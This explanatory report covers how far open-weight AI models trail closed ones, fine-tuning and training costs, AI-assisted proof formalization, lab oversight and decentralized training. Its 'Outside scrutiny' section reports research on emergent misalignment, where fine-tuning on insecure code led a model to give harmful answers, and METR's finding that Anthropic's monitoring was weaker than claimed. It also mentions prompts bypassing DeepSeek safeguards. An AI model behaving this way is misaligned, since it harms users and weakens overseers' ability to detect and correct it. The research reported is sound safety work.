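| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability, 2023–2025 | 3.5 months (90% range 1.1–5.3) |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, January–May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter test |
| Analysis of 17 benchmarks, 2026 | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| Analysis of 17 benchmarks, 2026 | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking skills | 4–7 months |
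| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking skills | 6–7 months |

Estimates of the lag vary partly because researchers treat near-ties differently. For each day from January to May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and looked for the last date on which no closed model was clearly better. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, it counted the open-weight model as level if that model came out ahead in at least 5% of simulated reruns. The average lag was four months under this rule and six months when the open-weight model needed the higher score outright.

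Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and it scored 151.6 on the index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. The uncertainty on both scores was several points, so whether Kimi K2.6 had caught up depends on the rule used to compare them.

Epoch AI also measured the gap in points. In early 2026, the best closed model led by an average of eight points, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight months apart. In its October 2025 study, Epoch AI found an average gap of seven points, with a 90% range from zero to 14. The gap has sometimes disappeared, as it did for a time in 2024, when Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 scored level with the best closed model. The change from three months to four is well within the uncertainty, so it does not establish that open-weight models are falling further behind.

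Private benchmarks give a longer lag, probably because public questions leak into training data and developers tune their models to do well on them. Closed labs do this as well, but open-weight developers seem to do it more. The choice of tests can also flatter a new model. On 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

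The private results are also biased, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through other hosting companies, and a badly configured host can make a model perform worse. The 8–10 month figure also rests on few comparisons, and an AI model made many of the initial decisions about which to include. Even so, private tests are probably a better guide to how a model will handle unfamiliar work.

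In AISI's tests, the lag also depended on the length of the task. In 70 short exercises, each testing a specific hacking skill, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a 32-step task that would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months before it. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence, because it has few such networks and cannot tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of what it was doing in a long task.

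Open-weight models partly made up for this by being cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full attempt on the network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker or defender with a fixed budget could therefore make more attempts with a weaker model. Comparing release dates doesn't account for this.

Studies differ on whether the lag is shrinking. AISI found that the cyber lag had narrowed from its level of 6–10 months for most of 2025, while the analysis of 17 benchmarks found that the general lag had grown since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. The research firm SemiAnalysis suggests that the gap widens each time a central lab makes an advance, such as reasoning models, then narrows as others work out what the lab did. If so, a measurement taken just after an advance will be very different from one taken a few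 months later.

AISI ran its tests soon after one of those jumps, in which Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest gains in hacking ability that AISI had ever recorded. GLM-5.2 matched only models from before the jump. AISI warned that it could not predict from its figures how quickly open-weight developers would make the same gains. Barry's later result for GLM-5.3 suggests that they remained about as far behind as before.

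These studies can count only models that someone outside the lab has tested, so the true gap is probably larger than the published one. Suppose a central lab uses a new model internally for three months before releasing it, and an open-weight developer releases a comparable model four months later, as soon as it is ready. The real gap is then seven months. Labs also keep some models from the public entirely, for safety or commercial reasons. With Mythos Preview, a lab announced a major advance that most developers could not use.

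### Whether the gap can close

Gundlach and colleagues argue that small developers will eventually come close to the leaders even if the leaders keep increasing their spending much faster. Their model starts from a scaling law, with L for the prediction error, or loss, and C for training compute:

L(C) = A × C^(−α) + L₀

They set A to 1070, α to 0.155 and L₀ to 1.7. L₀ is the error that no amount of compute can remove, because human text is never fully predictable. As compute grows, the first term shrinks towards zero.

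They then compare a leader with a "meek" developer that always spends $1,000 on training. Both start with the same compute, C₀. After t years, the difference between their losses is:

gap(t) = A × [(g_h × g_a)^t × C₀]^(−α) − A × [(g_h × g_a × g_i)^t × C₀]^(−α)

Here g_h is the yearly improvement in hardware (1.4), g_a is the improvement in training methods (2.8) and g_i is the growth in the leader's spending (about 3.6). Both developers benefit from g_h and g_a, but only the leader has g_i. With these values, the gap develops as follows:

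| Years from the start | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's spending as a multiple of the meek developer's | 1 | 3.6 | 45 | 580 | 340,000 | 200 million |
| Gap in loss | 0 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.03 |

The gap peaks after a little more than three years and then shrinks, although the leader's spending advantage keeps growing. By year 15, the leader spends about $200 billion on a run to stay 0.03 ahead. The timing is sensitive to α, and with a value from an older scaling law, the peak comes after about ten years.

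Gundlach and colleagues call the period in which the leaders are far ahead a "governance window". In that time, regulators can concentrate on a few organisations, and careful developers can learn to handle powerful models before everybody has them. The researchers also warn that a small group can accumulate power in the same period.

The wait can grow even as the gap in loss shrinks. In this model, the meek developer is almost five years behind the leader after ten years, and almost ten years behind after 20. The best open-weight developers have stayed within months of the leaders because their budgets have also grown quickly. The meek developer is much more like a volunteer group with a fixed budget.

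The argument also depends on whether small differences in loss matter. Gundlach and colleagues show that the leader's advantage lasts longer in tasks where many steps must all go right. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 20-step task in 82% of attempts, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time completes it in 36%. Small differences can also matter in a contest, where being slightly better than the opponent may be enough to win.

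The scaling law also assumes that all models learn from the same fixed body of human text. Leading labs increasingly use reinforcement learning and data written by other models, which may teach skills that no human text contains, and the three researchers are uncertain whether their result would still hold. They found that models priced at $0.50–1 per million tokens had moved much closer to the best ones on a test of general knowledge, but models with few parameters had not clearly done so. This is stronger evidence that advanced AI becomes cheap to use than that small developers will be able to train it themselves.

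*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of cheaper training. An access effect lets more developers reach a given level of performance, and a performance effect lets every developer, including the largest, get more from the same budget. The paper argues that large investors can therefore keep discovering new capabilities first, even as their older ones spread.

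Both papers treat efficiency as a benefit to everyone, so they differ mainly on how much the leader's extra performance is worth. The ideas in *Meek Models* fit work where performance has a natural limit, such as transcribing a clear recording, because a better model soon adds little. Scientific discovery has no obvious limit, so the first developer to reach a new ability may gain a great deal, as Pilz, Heim and Brown expect, even if others catch up a few months later.

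## What startups and independent researchers do with models made by others

A smaller developer's control over its product depends on whether it rents a model, downloads one or trains a small one itself.

### Four ways to build

| Method | What the smaller developer decides | What the supplier can still change or withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| API with tools and instructions | Instructions, tools, data the model can look up, checks on its answers | Price, usage limits, the model's behaviour, access itself |
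| Fine-tuning through a lab's service | Training examples, plus everything an API customer decides | The same as for an API; the lab also keeps the tuned weights |
| Fine-tuning or reinforcement learning on open weights | Training method, data, safeguards, where the model runs, when to replace it | Future releases and their licences, but not copies already downloaded |
| Small specialised model trained from scratch | Everything about the model | Nothing in the model; a cloud company can still raise the price of chips |

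An API customer writes software around the model without changing the model itself. The software sends instructions with each request and lets the model use tools, such as a search engine or a program that checks its work. Good tools can improve the results a lot. *Ax-Prover* (2025) describes a system that connects a language model to Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof. The system outperformed general-purpose models that had no Lean tools.

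With a fine-tuning service, the customer uploads examples and the lab trains a copy of its model on them. The lab then rents the copy to the customer, who never receives the weights and so cannot move the model to another host. If the lab retires the original model, the customer normally has to repeat the tuning on a newer one.

Open weights remove that problem and allow any kind of training, including reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning suits developers who have a dependable way to score a model's attempts. For example, a proof checker can accept or reject a proof automatically, but no program can reliably grade a legal memo.

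Training from scratch makes sense mainly for narrow tasks. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so a model with 1 billion parameters and 1 trillion training tokens needs about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is about 4,200 hours on an H100 chip, or $8,000–13,000 at $2–3 an hour. Collecting good data may cost more than the chips, and the model will contain far less knowledge than a large general one.

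### What fine-tuning costs

Fine-tuning every weight in a large model typically takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, because the computer stores the weight itself, the latest correction and a record of earlier corrections. A model with 70 billion weights needs about 1.1 terabytes, the combined memory of 14 H100 GPUs. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of this memory use by freezing the original weights and training a small set of added weights.

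A model stores its weights in large grids of numbers called matrices. LoRA replaces a matrix W with

W′ = W + B × A

where B and A are two much thinner matrices. Suppose W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, or about 67 million numbers. At rank 16, B has 8,192 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 8,192 columns. Their product is the same size as W, but training adjusts only 2 × 8,192 × 16 = 262,144 numbers, 1/256 of the original.

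The rank limits how complicated the change can be. A low rank is usually enough to teach a model a format, a style or a better use of what it has already learned, but it works less well for teaching a large body of new material.

If a developer adapts two matrices of this size in each of a model's 80 layers, the additions total 42 million numbers. They fit in a file of about 84 megabytes, compared with 140 gigabytes for the full 70-billion-parameter model in 16-bit form. A host can therefore keep one copy of the model in memory and serve many customers, each with their own small file.

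The computing time is also modest. Fine-tuning all 70 billion parameters on 100 million tokens takes 6 × 70 billion × 100 million = 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. One H100 running at a realistic speed would need about 30 hours for this, at a cost of $60–90, although the job has to be spread over several chips to fit in memory. LoRA doesn't calculate corrections for the frozen weights, which cuts the time to about 20 hours.

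Pre-training the same model on 15 trillion tokens would take 150,000 times as much compute as the full fine-tuning and cost $9–13 million. A run the size of Grok 4's would take about 12 million times as much as the fine-tuning. These comparisons exclude preparing examples and testing the result, which often cost more than the fine-tuning compute. Few developers get the settings right the first time, but 50 fine-tuning attempts would cost only $3,000–4,400 in chip time.

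Reinforcement learning takes more compute because the model has to produce its own training material. If the same model makes 16 attempts at each of 5,000 problems and writes 10,000 tokens per attempt, it generates 800 million tokens. Generating them and training on them once takes at least 310 H100-hours, ten times as many as the fine-tuning job. The actual number is higher because chips usually run less efficiently when generating text than when training.

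### Three projects in computer-checked mathematics

Mathematics offers unusually clear examples of what small teams can add to a model, because anyone can run a finished proof through a checker. Dmitriy Traytel, a computer scientist, had only a Claude subscription and a tool built by a colleague that gave Claude a live view of Isabelle, a proof checker similar to Lean. Claude spent three weeks turning a new result in financial mathematics into a checked proof of more than 100,000 lines (Traytel, 2026, *A Summer with Claude and Relative Arbitrage*).

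Traytel mostly encouraged the model to keep going, and admits to being "quite clueless" about the subject. But Anthropic's usage limits affected the work every day. Claude Fable 5 wrote until it reached what Traytel calls its "harsh token limits", and then Claude Opus 5 continued from Fable's notes and plans.

A second project combined an outside platform with a central lab's model. Two members of DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, built Prove2Me with two collaborators. The platform divides a large proof into linked statements that people and AI agents can work on in parallel (DAPLab, 2026). In 11 days, Claude used it to produce the first computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, proving 29,500 intermediate theorems and writing 13 million lines of Lean. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* notes that mathematicians had expected the job to take years.

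In October 2026, the startup Axiom Math released a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days and produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean.

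People planned the work by dividing the proof into 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks, according to 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026). Lead agents broke down difficult arguments, while others searched for existing results or wrote code. An agent that needed an unproved result could hand it to another agent. The agents wrote code faster than Lean could recheck it, so Axiom's engineers had to build a new caching system during the run. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 contributors, 26 of whom did engineering work.

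The project also needed expert mathematicians. Translating the old papers into Lean led to 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. The most serious involved a 1986 proof by John Walter, in which the agents found a counterexample to one step. Axiom consulted Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, who had worked on the original classification, and the mathematicians devised another route using a theory Solomon had published in 1976. Axiom's system then proved the new result that this route required.

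It is less clear which models Axiom used. 虎嗅网 names only Axiom's system, AxiomProver. ZenML's *Formal Verification and Verified AI for Mathematical Reasoning at Scale* (2025), from a software vendor's database of case studies, describes AxiomProver as foundation models further trained with reinforcement learning on Lean data. That suggests Axiom used open-weight models, which developers usually need for this kind of training, but some labs sell reinforcement learning as a service. Axiom may also have changed models before October. The project is good evidence that a startup can do first-rate work with adapted models, but it doesn't show how much Axiom depends on a central lab.

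Researchers led from Tsinghua University had been working on the same classification since January. By August their system had checked four of the classification's important theorems in 994,000 lines of code, but the full proof was still far from complete (韩, *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, 2026). The difference in speed is hard to attribute to any one cause. The Tsinghua system had to work out from the literature how the results depended on each other, while Axiom gave its agents a plan at the start.

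Axiom's system also leads a public ranking on Lean's website, with 264 hard problems solved, though the ranking covers only developers who submit solutions. In November the company released a checked version of the Stacks Project, a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry. In *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, Axiom invites researchers and AI agents to build on the 16 million lines of code, which central labs can also use.

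### Outside scrutiny

Small organisations also study how other companies' models fail, and can do some of this work through an API. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to some questions that had nothing to do with code.

To find out why, researchers needed to look inside a model. Soligo, Turner and colleagues, in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), produced the same effect in an open-weight Qwen model with rank-1 LoRA. They found a pattern of internal activity associated with the harmful answers, and suppressing that pattern largely prevented those answers. An API customer cannot see or change such activity. Downloaded weights also stay the same, so other researchers can repeat an experiment years later, whereas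 a hosted model may have changed or disappeared.

Outside evaluators need a central lab's cooperation to learn how it monitors its unreleased models, because open weights don't reveal this. In early 2026, METR, a nonprofit that assesses risks from advanced AI, ran a pilot study of agents used inside AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In May, after a review that included non-public material, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

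In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) was low as of July. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

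For this review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, though it did neither. The internal version included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

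By the time the review came out, Anthropic had agreed to broader terms. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six people and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions.

The first results followed on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but says the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A companion report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it "could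 accelerate other AI developers".

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges wrote in September, before METR published the later reviews. The criticisms in those reviews show that METR is willing to disagree with Anthropic in public, but they do not resolve the complaint about authority, because METR cannot make Anthropic act on its warnings.

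### Dependence on suppliers

A startup can rent a closed model only from the company that owns it or a few approved cloud partners. If the price rises, the startup can absorb the increase, pass it on to customers or rebuild its product around another model. Rebuilding takes time even when the other model is just as good, because instructions and tests written for one model often work less well with another.

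Contracts make it harder for companies to stop using a central lab's model. A company that has used Claude for two years may have millions of its answers and a record of which ones customers accepted. This data would be ideal for training a cheaper replacement, but the central labs' terms prohibit building competing models. Those terms protect the labs from distillation by rivals and also from customers who want to become independent.

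Access can end suddenly, as with the June 2026 withdrawal of Claude models. In June 2025, Anthropic cut most of programming tool maker Windsurf's direct access to several Claude models with less than a week's notice. The press had reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, and Anthropic did not want to supply a competitor. A startup can reduce this risk by regularly testing its product with a second model, at some extra cost.

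Anthropic also sold its own programming tool, Claude Code, which competed with Windsurf's. Suppliers often enter their customers' markets. They can see which uses of their models are growing, and they get the model at cost while their customers pay full price. The same happens in mathematics, where Anthropic published its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem only weeks before Axiom began its run. A startup is safer if it has something the lab would struggle to copy, such as private data, specialist staff or long-standing customers.

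Open weights reduce several of these risks. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026), from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, explains that competition between hosts pushes prices towards the cost of computing. A startup that dislikes one host can move to another and keep the same model.

Teams that run open models are difficult to count, because a company can download the weights without telling anyone. The available figures measure usage instead. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in December 2025 that open models made up 11% of large companies' use of language models, down from 19% a year earlier. At about the same time, open models handled roughly a third of the text that passed through OpenRouter, which is popular with independent developers who compare prices. Both figures predate Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, so the current shares may be considerably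 higher.

The Manhattan Institute calls Chinese labs "the global default" for developers who want a model they can download and modify. Companies that sell chips and cloud services have encouraged the shift to open weights. After Kimi K3 came out, Nvidia's chief executive, Microsoft and Meta signed a public letter supporting open-weight models. Axios points out that the signatories probably expect such models to increase demand for their own products.

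Developers who use open weights still depend on other companies for new releases. The Manhattan Institute argues that many choose Chinese models because American companies publish weights too irregularly to plan around. It also cites government tests in which prompts could bypass the safeguards on DeepSeek's models much more easily than those on American models.

The institute proposes giving American labs the exemption from antitrust law that they want in order to cooperate against security threats, including distillation. In return, the labs would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation. Startups could plan around these releases, but the labs would be helping their own competitors and would probably agree only if they valued the exemption highly. In the meantime, a startup can keep using the weights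 it already has, though these will fall further behind each time a rival adopts a newer model.

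## How community projects pool computing power and make decisions

Developers who do not want to depend on another company's releases can train a model together. Some share a supercomputer or a donated cluster of chips. Others link their own machines over the internet, so they do not need one large data centre. Governments also pay for computing power that researchers and small companies can apply to use. Many of these projects let anyone take part, but the people who employ the staff or control the machines make most decisions.

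### Sharing one machine

More than 1,000 researchers took part in BigScience, the project that trained the language model BLOOM in 2022. The company Hugging Face coordinated the work, and French public agencies provided time on Jean Zay, a state-owned supercomputer near Paris. Volunteers formed working groups on subjects such as data and ethics. The project released BLOOM under a licence that prohibits a list of harmful uses. The model has 176 billion parameters and was trained on 366 billion tokens, so training took about 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

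Apertus came from a much smaller group of institutions: ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss national supercomputing centre. Its largest version, from September 2025, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Training took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 16 times as much as BLOOM. The team excluded text from websites that had opted out of AI crawling, including text collected before they opted out.

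Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) praises the Swiss consortium for releasing its weights, data and training code, which is unusual. Mozilla checked 16 notable open releases in August 2026, and none included the account of its training data that the Open Source Initiative, which defines open-source licences, asks for.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, trained one version of its first OLMo model on LUMI, a public supercomputer in Finland. In 2025, the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised Ai2 $152 million over five years. On 30 November 2026, Ai2 began a week of fully open releases that includes tools for training models. It still needs money from companies, including some that run their own AI labs. Google is giving it about $5 million, plus $1.8 million in cloud credits, to turn a Google weather model into an open climate tool, according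 to *Ai2 gets $5M from Google* (Bishop, 2026).

### Public computing programmes

Public computing programmes support many separate projects. An applicant describes the work, and reviewers decide how much computing time it gets. The applicant then makes most decisions about the model, within the programme's terms.

The National Science Foundation has run a pilot of the National AI Research Resource since January 2024. The pilot combines government computers with computing time and other support from companies, and has supported hundreds of research projects. California's version, CalCompute, is at an earlier stage. Under a September 2025 state law, a consortium will design a public computing cluster and report by 1 January 2027, but only if the legislature funds the work.

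The European Union had chosen 19 "AI factories" by October 2025. These are centres, mostly built around public supercomputers, where startups and researchers can get computing time and advice. The EU also plans up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. If those chips were only as fast as H100s, one gigafactory working on nothing else could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in just under five months. But many users would share it, and a programme that divides its chips among hundreds of projects cannot also train one of the largest models.

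### How training over the internet works

Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* explains that chips training the same model in a data centre exchange updates several times a second. Ordinary internet connections are far too slow for this. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) over typical home connections would take about 5,000 years if the machines exchanged full updates after every step.

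The usual solution is to exchange updates much less often:

1. Every site starts with an identical copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy alone for many steps, using its own portion of the data.
3. It subtracts its new weights from the old ones. The difference is its update.
4. It compresses the update, for example by sending only the largest changes and rounding them.
5. The sites average their updates and apply the result to the shared model. They all then have the same weights again, and the next round begins.

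If θ stands for the shared weights, θᵣ for the weights at site r after training alone, and R for the number of sites, the last step is

θ_new = θ − α × [(θ − θ₁) + (θ − θ₂) + … + (θ − θ_R)] / R

When α is 1, the new model is the average of all the sites' models. A smaller α makes the shared model change less with each update.

Suppose a model has 10 billion parameters and each takes two bytes. A full update is 20 gigabytes, or 160 gigabits, and takes 1,600 seconds (about 27 minutes) to send over a 100-megabit-per-second connection. Suppose also that training takes 100,000 steps of 23 seconds each, roughly the pace of INTELLECT-1, an early training run over the internet by the startup Prime Intellect.

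| Steps between exchanges | Number of exchanges | Total time spent exchanging | Share of time the chips are training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 5.1 years | 1.4% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 19 days | 59% |
| 500 | 200 | 3.7 days | 88% |

The training itself takes 27 days in each case. Some averaging methods move twice as much data, which would double the exchange times, but exchanging every 500 steps would still be practical.

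Compression further reduces the data sent. In *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), each participant sends only 64 of every 4,096 numbers in its update. Each number sent takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so the update averages 0.22 bits per parameter, 146 times less than the usual 32. An update for the 10-billion-parameter model would shrink to 0.27 gigabytes and take 22 seconds to upload. Each site also has to download everyone else's updates, so with 20 sites an exchange would take about seven minutes. Sites store the changes they leave out and add most of their value to their next update.

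These methods make the model somewhat worse. The sites' copies of the model diverge while they train separately, and averaging them does not fully correct this. Epoch AI cites research in which going from one site to eight had the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If that pattern held, 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute for the same result, though nobody has tested it at that scale.

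Every site in this method needs enough memory for the whole model, which rules out most home computers. Pluralis Research, another startup, instead splits the model. In *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), the model has seven parts, and each volunteer's machine holds one part and passes its results to a machine that holds the next part. The system shrinks these messages about a hundredfold so that they fit through a home connection. It also finds another route when a machine disappears, which happened 607 times during a 40-day run.

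Reinforcement learning is better suited to training over the internet, because most of the work is generating attempts at problems, which machines can do separately. More than 800 machines contributed to INTELLECT-2, a version of Alibaba's QwQ-32B that Prime Intellect trained this way in 2025. The finished model seems to have done worse than QwQ-32B in at least one independent comparison, though the method of reinforcement learning may be the cause.

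### How large these runs have become

The table lists INTELLECT-1 and the main later runs that trained a model from scratch over the internet. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%. Lidin and colleagues tested the first three models under the same conditions. The FLOP figures come from the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Participants | Result |
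|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 14 approved sites at once | 32.7% on MMLU |
| Psyche Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Approved participants only | 24.2% on MMLU |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | At least 70, no approval needed | 67.1% on MMLU |
| Pluralis-8B (July 2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | 330 machines, open to anyone | Close to the same model trained in a data centre |

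Covenant-72B is the strongest evidence that the method works. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, slightly above the 65.6% of Meta's Llama 2 70B, with a little over half the compute, but it did worse on some other tests. Its chips spent about 94% of their time training, compared with 82% for INTELLECT-1. The version of Consilience that Lidin and colleagues tested did no better than guessing.

But Llama 2 dates from 2023, and models have improved enormously since then. The chat version of Covenant-72B scores 26% on the MATH benchmark. The smallest model that DeepSeek distilled from R1, with only 1.5 billion parameters, scored 84% on a version of the same test. The testing methods differed, but not by enough to explain the gap. A group that wants a useful model will usually do better adapting someone else's weights than pre-training its own over the internet.

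Grok 4 used about 1,000 times as much compute as Covenant-72B. Apertus, which a few institutions trained on a public supercomputer, used 13 times as much as Covenant-72B and far more than any of the other internet projects. Epoch AI found that the compute used in the largest internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the central labs, but thought the internet runs were unlikely to catch up this decade. The runs in the table give less reason to expect rapid growth, since Covenant-72B used less than twice as much compute as Consilience, and Pluralis-8B used far less than either.

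How much larger a model community projects could train depends on how many people contribute machines. At its peak, Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, had enough computing power to perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. That is 40 times the computation used to train Covenant-72B and similar to the amount used for the leading models of 2023 and 2024. The comparison is generous, because simulating proteins is very different from training a language model.

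Companies that develop these methods also have other options. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3, its larger successor to INTELLECT-2, in a conventional centralised setting.

### Who made the decisions in Marin

Marin is unusually well documented because it publishes its experiments and discussions as it works. David Hall and Percy Liang started the project at Stanford University in 2024. It now belongs to Open Athena, a nonprofit that employs all of Marin's full-time engineers. Marin calls itself an "open lab" and invites anyone to propose or run experiments, which it records on the software site GitHub.

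In August 2026, Marin began training a model with 535 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active for each token. The Jen-Hsun and Lori Huang Foundation, the family foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, paid for the computing power, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). Pre-training on 18 trillion tokens finished on 5 November. It took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times as much as Covenant-72B but 1/200 of Grok 4's total.

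Ten people worked full-time on Marin when the run began. Hall (2026) writes in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that Larry Dial led the design of the model and the training method. Will Held took charge of much of the data and performance testing, while Isaac Hodes reduced a long list of experiments to the questions the team had to answer before launch. Hall, a co-founder, was on holiday and then ill during the final preparations, and the others launched without him.

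*Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how the Marin team chose its data mixture largely by experiment. The team started with 152 open datasets containing 25 trillion tokens, removed duplicates and deleted whole documents flagged for containing benchmark text. It then trained about 1,000 small models on different mixtures to estimate which mixture would give the best results. People still had to make some choices, such as which benchmarks to judge the results by. Most of the text also came from a handful of other open-source labs, so Marin inherited many of their decisions about what to collect.

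The donated computing also shaped the model's design. Marin received 768 of Nvidia's GB200 chips in July and had to finish by December. Dial (2026), in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*, recalls that the team asked every week whether another week of tuning would produce a better model than launching immediately. The team allowed about 25 days for preparation, 80 for training and 15 for delays. It preferred designs that had already worked in its smaller runs, because a failed run would have used up the donated computing. It also wanted the model to resemble others in the research literature, so that its first large reinforcement learning runs could build on published results.

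Before training, the team published a forecast of how well the finished model would predict text, based on runs 300 times smaller. Outsiders could follow the training live, so they could see whether the project was keeping to its plan and object if it wasn't, but they had no vote. A central lab usually reveals far less about a run, though its employees make the decisions in much the same way.

Marin's openness also limits what a safety test can achieve. If a test of the finished model went badly, Open Athena could withhold the weights, but the code and data recipe would already be public, so another group with enough chips could repeat the training run. BigScience tried to limit misuse of BLOOM through its licence, but a licence is unlikely to deter criminals.

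The participants have their own interests. Nvidia benefits when more organisations train models, and Liang co-founded Together AI, a company that sells services for open models, as 虎嗅网's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) points out. The public record makes it easier to check whether such interests have influenced the work, and it includes unflattering results. Feuer (2026), in *Post-Training in the Open*, puts Snowball, Marin's previous model, nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size, and complains that very little good data for reinforcement learning is publicly available.

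### When members disagree

Anyone with suitable hardware could help train Covenant-72B without approval, but participants had no say over the model. Covenant AI, the company that organised the run, chose the design and the training text, and released the model under the Apache licence, which allows almost any use. During training, a program called a validator selected which participants' updates to use. It tested whether the model made fewer errors after applying an update, and marked down participants who seemed to have copied someone else's work. On average, 24 participants were active at a time, and the validator accepted updates from 17 of them.

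Each contributor to the run needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which together cost several hundred thousand dollars. TAO Daily's *The Bittensor Schism* says the contributors used "commodity GPUs and ordinary home internet connections", which makes the run sound far more accessible than it was.

The contributors earned tokens on Bittensor, a cryptocurrency network that runs many AI projects. On 9 April 2026, a month after publishing its results, Covenant AI announced that it was leaving. Its founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder, Jacob Steeves, of controlling the network, which nobody was supposed to do, and called its governance "decentralization theatre" (The Block, *'It is decentralization theatre'*, 2026). Three people have to approve upgrades to the network, and Dare claimed that Steeves in effect controlled all three. Dare also said that Steeves had suspended token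 payments to Covenant's projects and taken away Covenant's power to moderate its own discussion channels.

Steeves denied having any special power over payments. According to TAO Daily, a news site for Bittensor's community, he said he had sold some of his holdings in Covenant's projects because they were not running, and that anyone's sale affects payments in the same way. He also said he had only temporarily prevented Dare from deleting criticism. Dare sold tokens worth about $10 million within hours of the announcement, and many members accused him of profiting at their expense. The price of Bittensor's main token fell at least 15%.

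It is hard to tell from public statements who behaved worse. But even if Steeves's account is accurate, one large investor could reduce a project's income by selling, which a small contributor could not do. Steeves responded by proposing rules under which a team's control of a project would depend on how long it committed its own tokens, and investors could move their support to another team. That would give more influence to investors, who are not necessarily the people supplying the chips.

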